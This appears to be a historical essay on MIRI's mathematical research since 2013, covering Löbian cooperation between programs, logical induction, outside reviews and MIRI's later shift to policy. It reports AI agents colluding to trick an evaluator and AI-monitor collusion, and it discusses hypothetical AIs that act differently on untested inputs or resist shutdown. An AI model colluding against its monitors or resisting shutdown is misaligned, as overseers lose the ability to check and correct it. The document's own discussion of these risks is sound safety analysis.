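In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. The problem changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose.

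Researchers in the 1980s already knew of one program that could cooperate safely, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even trivially. The paper therefore studies programs that base their choice on what an opponent does, however its code is written. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

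Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet, by Löb's theorem, though this is much less obvious. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". Given the code of the two programs, PA can prove that if φ has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate. So PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

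The theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor thus makes cooperation possible here. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common.

FairBot has a flaw, however. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and take 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot avoids this by making two checks, and it cooperates only if both succeed:

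- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because the second check uses the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists if PA is consistent, but an inconsistent system would prove everything. PA cannot prove its own consistency, whereas PA+1 has it as an axiom. Once PA+1 has been used to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot and FairBot are in the same circular position as two FairBots, and they cooperate by Löb's theorem.

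| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

Before MIRI's workshop, Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues credit that draft. They added PrudentBot and a general theory of such programs, along with software that works out how any two of them will play. They also looked for a way to define the best such program, but found obstacles to every natural definition they tried.

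### From endless searches to checked proofs

FairBot may have to search forever, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch solved much of this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots that give up after k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough. It is unclear how large k must be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of problems for mathematicians, includes the open question of how much longer the proof of the conclusion must be than the proof of the premise. With a good bound, a programmer would know how much searching the FairBots must do to cooperate.

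Later researchers have taken up the cooperation results more than the other two. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reuses the FairBot argument in an appendix, and two 2026 papers checked results of this kind in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs with limited searches. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) went further in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with about 159,000 lines of Lean, written mostly by AI agents over two months. They also cite separate work by Berns, who formalized the original 2013 programs with their unlimited searches.

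Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about the limited FairBot, which they call "DupocBot", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because each searches for a proof that the other defects and, by Löb's theorem, one exists. The open problem was what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specify, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. No program can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot must be the one that defects.

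Other pairings remain undecided because a program sometimes needs to prove that its opponent's search will fail. In 2013, PrudentBot handled this by using the stronger system PA+1, but a program with a fixed budget can only search for longer. It is an open problem in logic whether a proof that a search of k symbols fails can fit into about k symbols.

Cooperation was the goal in 2013, but in their 2026 paper Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a potential safety problem because it could be collusion, for instance between an AI and another AI that is supposed to monitor it. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds multiplied. When the programs could read each other's code in full, every population they tried in their main experiment ended in complete cooperation. When programs had only partial information, more of it generally led to more cooperation.

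They also proved that without transparency, when each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. Here, that means both defect. Someone who can only test an AI from outside is in roughly this position, since the AI could behave differently on inputs nobody tried. The paper's opening example is a set of 2026 incidents in which OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Löb's theorem does not explain what those agents did, because they cooperated without proving theorems about each other's code.

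### Logical induction

Most of the workshops after April 2013 dealt partly with logical uncertainty, the question of what probabilities to give mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

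Their solution treats probabilities as prices. For each mathematical sentence there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. New theorems arrive day by day while traders buy and sell shares. A reasoner satisfies the criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. A strategy is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computation time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

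Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition, because some trader could exploit any lasting mistake. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could sell the share for digit after digit and grow rich without limit. Unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits, the price must settle at about 10 cents. For similar reasons, a logical inductor learns that a program's outputs always fall in a certain range well before it can prove this, and its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. The shares are also more than bets on what will be proved, because even a sentence that is impossible to prove can keep a probability above zero, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains.

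Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding more each day, and limits how much each can lose. It then combines them into a single firm and searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day. As in the 2013 paper on truth, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. But each day's trading involves only finitely many sentences, and approximate prices are good enough, so a computer can find suitable prices by trying one set after another.

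This is not a workable way to run a real system, and the paper calls its account "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes its resources and has no way of selecting the questions worth working on. The guarantees also hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that might take, so a logical inductor could give absurd probabilities for longer than anyone would wait and still satisfy the criterion.

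Logical induction was still a large advance on the questions of 2013. The earlier paper had shown that a system's beliefs about its own probabilities could be accurate to within any margin, but not how to compute those probabilities. A logical inductor is computable, and it learns to be accurate about its own current beliefs. It also handles sentences like G. If the price of "this share costs less than 50 cents today" is clearly below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders profit by buying. If the price is clearly above 50 cents, the sentence is false and they profit by selling, so over time the price settles very close to 50 cents.

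Logical induction is also easier to connect with MIRI's growth than the 2013 papers are. All five authors worked at MIRI, which had recruited four of them in 2014 and 2015. The fifth, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had been a visiting researcher in 2014.

The Löbian obstacle was only partly resolved. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which an agent that relies on proof cannot do in general. But they form beliefs and do not choose actions, so the result gives no rule for deciding whether to build a particular successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and describes the probabilistic approach of 2013 as a partial workaround. The paper replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

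## How outside experts and MIRI itself judged the research

### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, ten weeks after the summer challenge closed, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei to defend MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three critics kept telling one another that the strategy was bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI later published a list of twelve disagreements, in wording that all five approved.

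Steinhardt doubted that logical methods would scale up to human-level AI. He preferred statistical methods, which can be robust without strong assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee holds only under conditions like those of the tests, and that an AI leaves those conditions when it becomes far more intelligent. In his example, an AI's goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, and after 10,000 good results its programmers conclude that it will always produce happiness. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with smiling faces instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI that brittle would break down before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the world perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. An AI with false beliefs can notice the mistake when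 its predictions fail, but it gets no comparable signal when its goal is wrong.

Yudkowsky thought logic was a bad fit for describing the world. He wanted an AI that reasons about the world with probabilities, and proofs only about how it rewrites itself. This assumed that its builders would design it for safety from the start. According to the Open Philanthropy transcript, he also thought that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Developers train these on data instead of designing them piece by piece, so it is hard to see how such proofs would apply to them. But Yudkowsky's worry about testing, which was MIRI's reason for wanting such a method, applies at least as much to a network whose makers cannot interpret its workings.

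Karnofsky agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and for that reason thought MIRI should wait until more advanced AI gave researchers much better tools and something to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave time for such research, and that nobody knew whether an AI could be both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

Karnofsky's forecast about the tools now looks good. AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026, and AI agents did most of the proof-writing when Duclaux and colleagues extended the work on cooperation between programs. But Karnofsky was talking mainly about philosophical problems. Many of these still have no exact statement, so skill at proving exact statements is only indirect evidence that AI can help with them. The new proofs also don't show that enough time remains to use the tools, or that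 the tools are safe. In autumn 2026 MIRI cited "a series of rogue AI incidents" as one reason for the new public debate about AI.

Amodei thought that academics could turn MIRI's problems into mathematics themselves from a description in English, so MIRI did not need to do it first. Yudkowsky said he would treasure anyone who could do this, but did not expect to find many. He thought MIRI had to do 50 to 80% of the work before it could hand a problem to others.

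Yudkowsky and Steinhardt then discussed an example, an AI that can rewrite itself and yet lets people switch it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that must stop whenever it reads a 1 in a certain place. Yudkowsky objected that this described the machine on which a mind runs, and that an intelligent agent would build itself another machine without the switch. He imagined an agent that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible. It can't do so once it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, and the problem is to design it so that it doesn't. After several more attempts Steinhardt said he understood, but he thought researchers had to solve other problems first. The exchange gives some support to each side, since an able researcher had misread a description in English but one conversation had corrected him.

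The meeting also corrected Steinhardt's assumption that MIRI thought it had to overcome the Löbian obstacle to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky said that the obstacle might never arise in a real AI, and that he valued it as a problem because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on. His answer fits the reasons MIRI gave in April 2013 for starting with mathematics, but it makes the theorems less important, because a solution would have been a way into the subject of self-modification and perhaps nothing more. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what to value, but Yudkowsky had no equally crisp problem to offer on that subject.

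### Wei Dai's objections

The critics at the meeting mostly feared that MIRI's mathematics would be useless, but Wei Dai feared that it would do harm. Dai, a prominent LessWrong contributor, had argued since 2004 against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. In his 2013 post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he considered how well people had solved philosophical problems in the past and concluded that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the different ones it would face.

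Dai also argued with Muehlhauser on LessWrong that year, saying that AI safety problems are closely tied to problems of making AI more capable. Some people attracted by the workshops would therefore drift into capability work, and their papers would attract others. If MIRI later decided this was dangerous, it would have no way to stop them. Dai wanted MIRI to draw talented people into strategy instead, for instance by holding workshops on it.

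Muehlhauser conceded much of the argument. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built advanced AI, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. But he still preferred an AI with 120 points' worth of safety effort to one with 40. Dai was unsure even of this, because goals that would produce great suffering may differ only slightly from good ones, so an almost Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one. Muehlhauser accepted the point and argued that work on Friendly AI was the best way to find out how large the risk was.

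When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had yielded, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far". He hoped to learn what kinds of researchers the work needed, how hard it was, and how much of it outsiders could do. He soon gave a partial answer in his review of 2013, writing that people who treated the problems simply as mathematics contributed little.

### Open Philanthropy's review

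The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose executive director was Karnofsky. MIRI chose five of what it considered its best results from the previous 18 months:

- a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in HOL, a logic used in real proof-checking software
- an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors"
- a paper on "inductive coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues
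- a paper on learning from feedback that may arrive very late, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) read each of the four papers, all but the first of which concerned logical uncertainty. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student helped judge MIRI's progress as outside reviewers. MIRI wanted logical induction kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safe AI. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

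Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, the programme that had grown out of its turn to mathematics. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning looks by far the most likely route to transformative AI.

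Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of Kosoy's paper varied widely. The advisors' discussion suggested that the reviewed work as a whole was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They expected a supervised student to do substantially more. The comparison is harsh because MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the five results were only part of its output.

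MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. If that is true, their reaction is weak evidence about how much progress MIRI had made. But the prediction fits poorly with part of MIRI's 2013 case for mathematics, which was that anyone with the right training could quickly understand a crisp problem. Three years later, MIRI did not expect computer science professors to see the value of its answers without much more discussion.

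Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and because older papers might have involved Christiano. The review therefore did not cover the papers of 2013. It also did not cover a second research programme, on machine learning, that MIRI had announced in May 2016.

The people who judged the work's relevance already had a history with MIRI. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against its strategy in 2013, as had Karnofsky, who took part in the grant decision. Christiano had helped start the programme at the November 2012 workshop. He was the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem, but it might also reflect a liking for questions he had chosen to work on.

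MIRI could have used $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000. Open Philanthropy wanted to allow for the chance that its own assessment was wrong, to increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's limited contact with academia, its lack of experience with machine learning, and a communication style that had put some mainstream AI researchers off the whole subject. The last two are serious problems for a programme that hoped to win over academics with mathematics.

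### A larger grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the amount it had decided against in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

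The funder was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. But it now had a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because nobody else was doing anything like it. That is a reason to bet on the research, though one anonymous review is a narrow basis for doing so. However, the result that changed the funder's mind was the only one of the five that no outsider had assessed in 2016, which suggests that the first review had underrated MIRI's best work.

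A comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, later defended the caution of 2016. The commenter wrote that more money then would have paid for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to try to build a self-improving Friendly AI. Dai had worried about the same danger, but Open Philanthropy's stated doubts were about the research itself, so the danger does not explain its decision.

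### MIRI changes course

By the time the larger grant arrived, MIRI's leaders had already moved on from the programme that earned it to new research, which they began in 2017 and kept mostly secret. According to MIRI (2020), the aims included "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and forms of machine reasoning whose internal workings people could understand. Soares described the work he was most excited about as a search for a practical basis for safe AI that did not depend on the training methods of modern machine learning.

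In December 2020 Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly to finish before advanced AI arrived. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or turned to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times its 2015 spending, and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

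Soares's phrase "largely failed" referred only to the work begun in 2017, not to MIRI's earlier turn to mathematics. A MIRI employee clarified this in a later online discussion and added that Agent Foundations research was continuing. The update containing that phrase also described new theoretical work by Garrabrant on how to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings, and by Kosoy on reasoning when none of the available hypotheses is true. MIRI's leaders had found an approach they preferred to the older programme by 2017, which is clearer evidence of how they judged it.

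MIRI (2024) announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make such AI safe in time. It said little of the necessary progress had occurred anywhere, "including at MIRI". It had also found politicians and the public more receptive in 2023 than it expected. In October 2013, Karnofsky and Amodei had said it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky had said it was hard. MIRI's later experience supports Karnofsky and Amodei on getting people to listen, though that is easier than getting them to act.

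Not everyone agreed with the change. In a note attached to the announcement, a staff member named Lisa wrote that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that MIRI could use its Agent Foundations experience to develop theory for regulators. One reader pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. On that view, slow progress shows that a few related ideas have not worked, but it is much weaker evidence about whether theory could work.

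MIRI's Agent Foundations team ended later in 2024. A commenter on MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI 2024) wrote that a new network had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but had received relatively little, so the researchers would apparently have to apply individually. The 2013 appeal had spoken of endowments for researchers. Another commenter called for a post-mortem on the 2013 decision to turn to technical research.

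MIRI (2024) wrote at the end of that year that research on making AI safe, its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgement covers the mathematics of 2013, but it is about speed. MIRI did not say that the theorems were worthless or that it had been wrong to look for them.

In 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). It aimed to raise $6 million, with a grant matching the first $1.6 million, and asked donors to fund its efforts to raise the alarm. In the appeal, MIRI described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, omitting any turn to mathematics in 2013. This conflicts with its announcement of January 2024, in which it described its work from about 2006 to 2012 as mainly community-building.

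In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* introduced a news channel about AI and repeated the call for a global halt. MIRI's publications that autumn included policy memos, one of which collected Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI.

### The argument reopened

In a discussion of the 2025 appeal, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had been great successes and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", saying it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee thought the big research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

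The employee gave no examples or measure of the team's influence, and so left the reader's second question unanswered. Later work on logical induction and on programs that use proofs to cooperate supports part of the claim, but ideas can be basic to a discussion without making any AI safer.

Another participant raised Yudkowsky's old doubts about neural networks, quoting Clara Collier's magazine review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier complained that the technology had changed completely while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same. The employee replied that the type of AI had never been crucial to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe. This may be a good defence of MIRI's warnings, but it is a weaker defence of the research, since theorems about agents that reason by proof are more useful if real AI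 resembles such agents.

Dai returned to his old criticism in late 2025, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was bad even given what people knew then, because it relied on new and untested philosophy. A small team could never be sure it had found every hidden danger, so it would either never launch its AI or launch it recklessly. Success would have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world would not have agreed to. He also argued that the plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

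One commenter disagreed, partly as devil's advocate, arguing that any project to build such an AI would face the first four problems, so Dai had to compare MIRI's plan with a real alternative. On the race, Dai had pointed out that a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 introduced Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, to the idea of AI with general intelligence, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The commenter replied that giving talks and making introductions was a separate decision from trying to build a Friendly AI, and that DeepMind had taken a very different technical path. This is a fair defense of the mathematical research, because MIRI's workshops and the talks did not depend on each other.

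Commenters also disputed whether the plan had existed. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a different strategy, in which MIRI would make technical progress, create a public field of research, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Others cited documents from 2001 in which Yudkowsky already planned to build a Friendly AI. Evidence from 2013 supports both accounts. MIRI promised in its summer appeal to recruit a team for Friendly AI, while Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement". Dai's objections are strong against a small group that means to launch such an AI, but weaker against publishing theorems that anyone can use. His main worry about publishing was that the work would speed up AI in general.

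Dai preferred to slow AI down and first make people more intelligent, for instance by genetic selection of embryos. MIRI has since come close to this view. Its January 2024 announcement noted that Yudkowsky and Soares both thought people should not try to make such AI safe at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.
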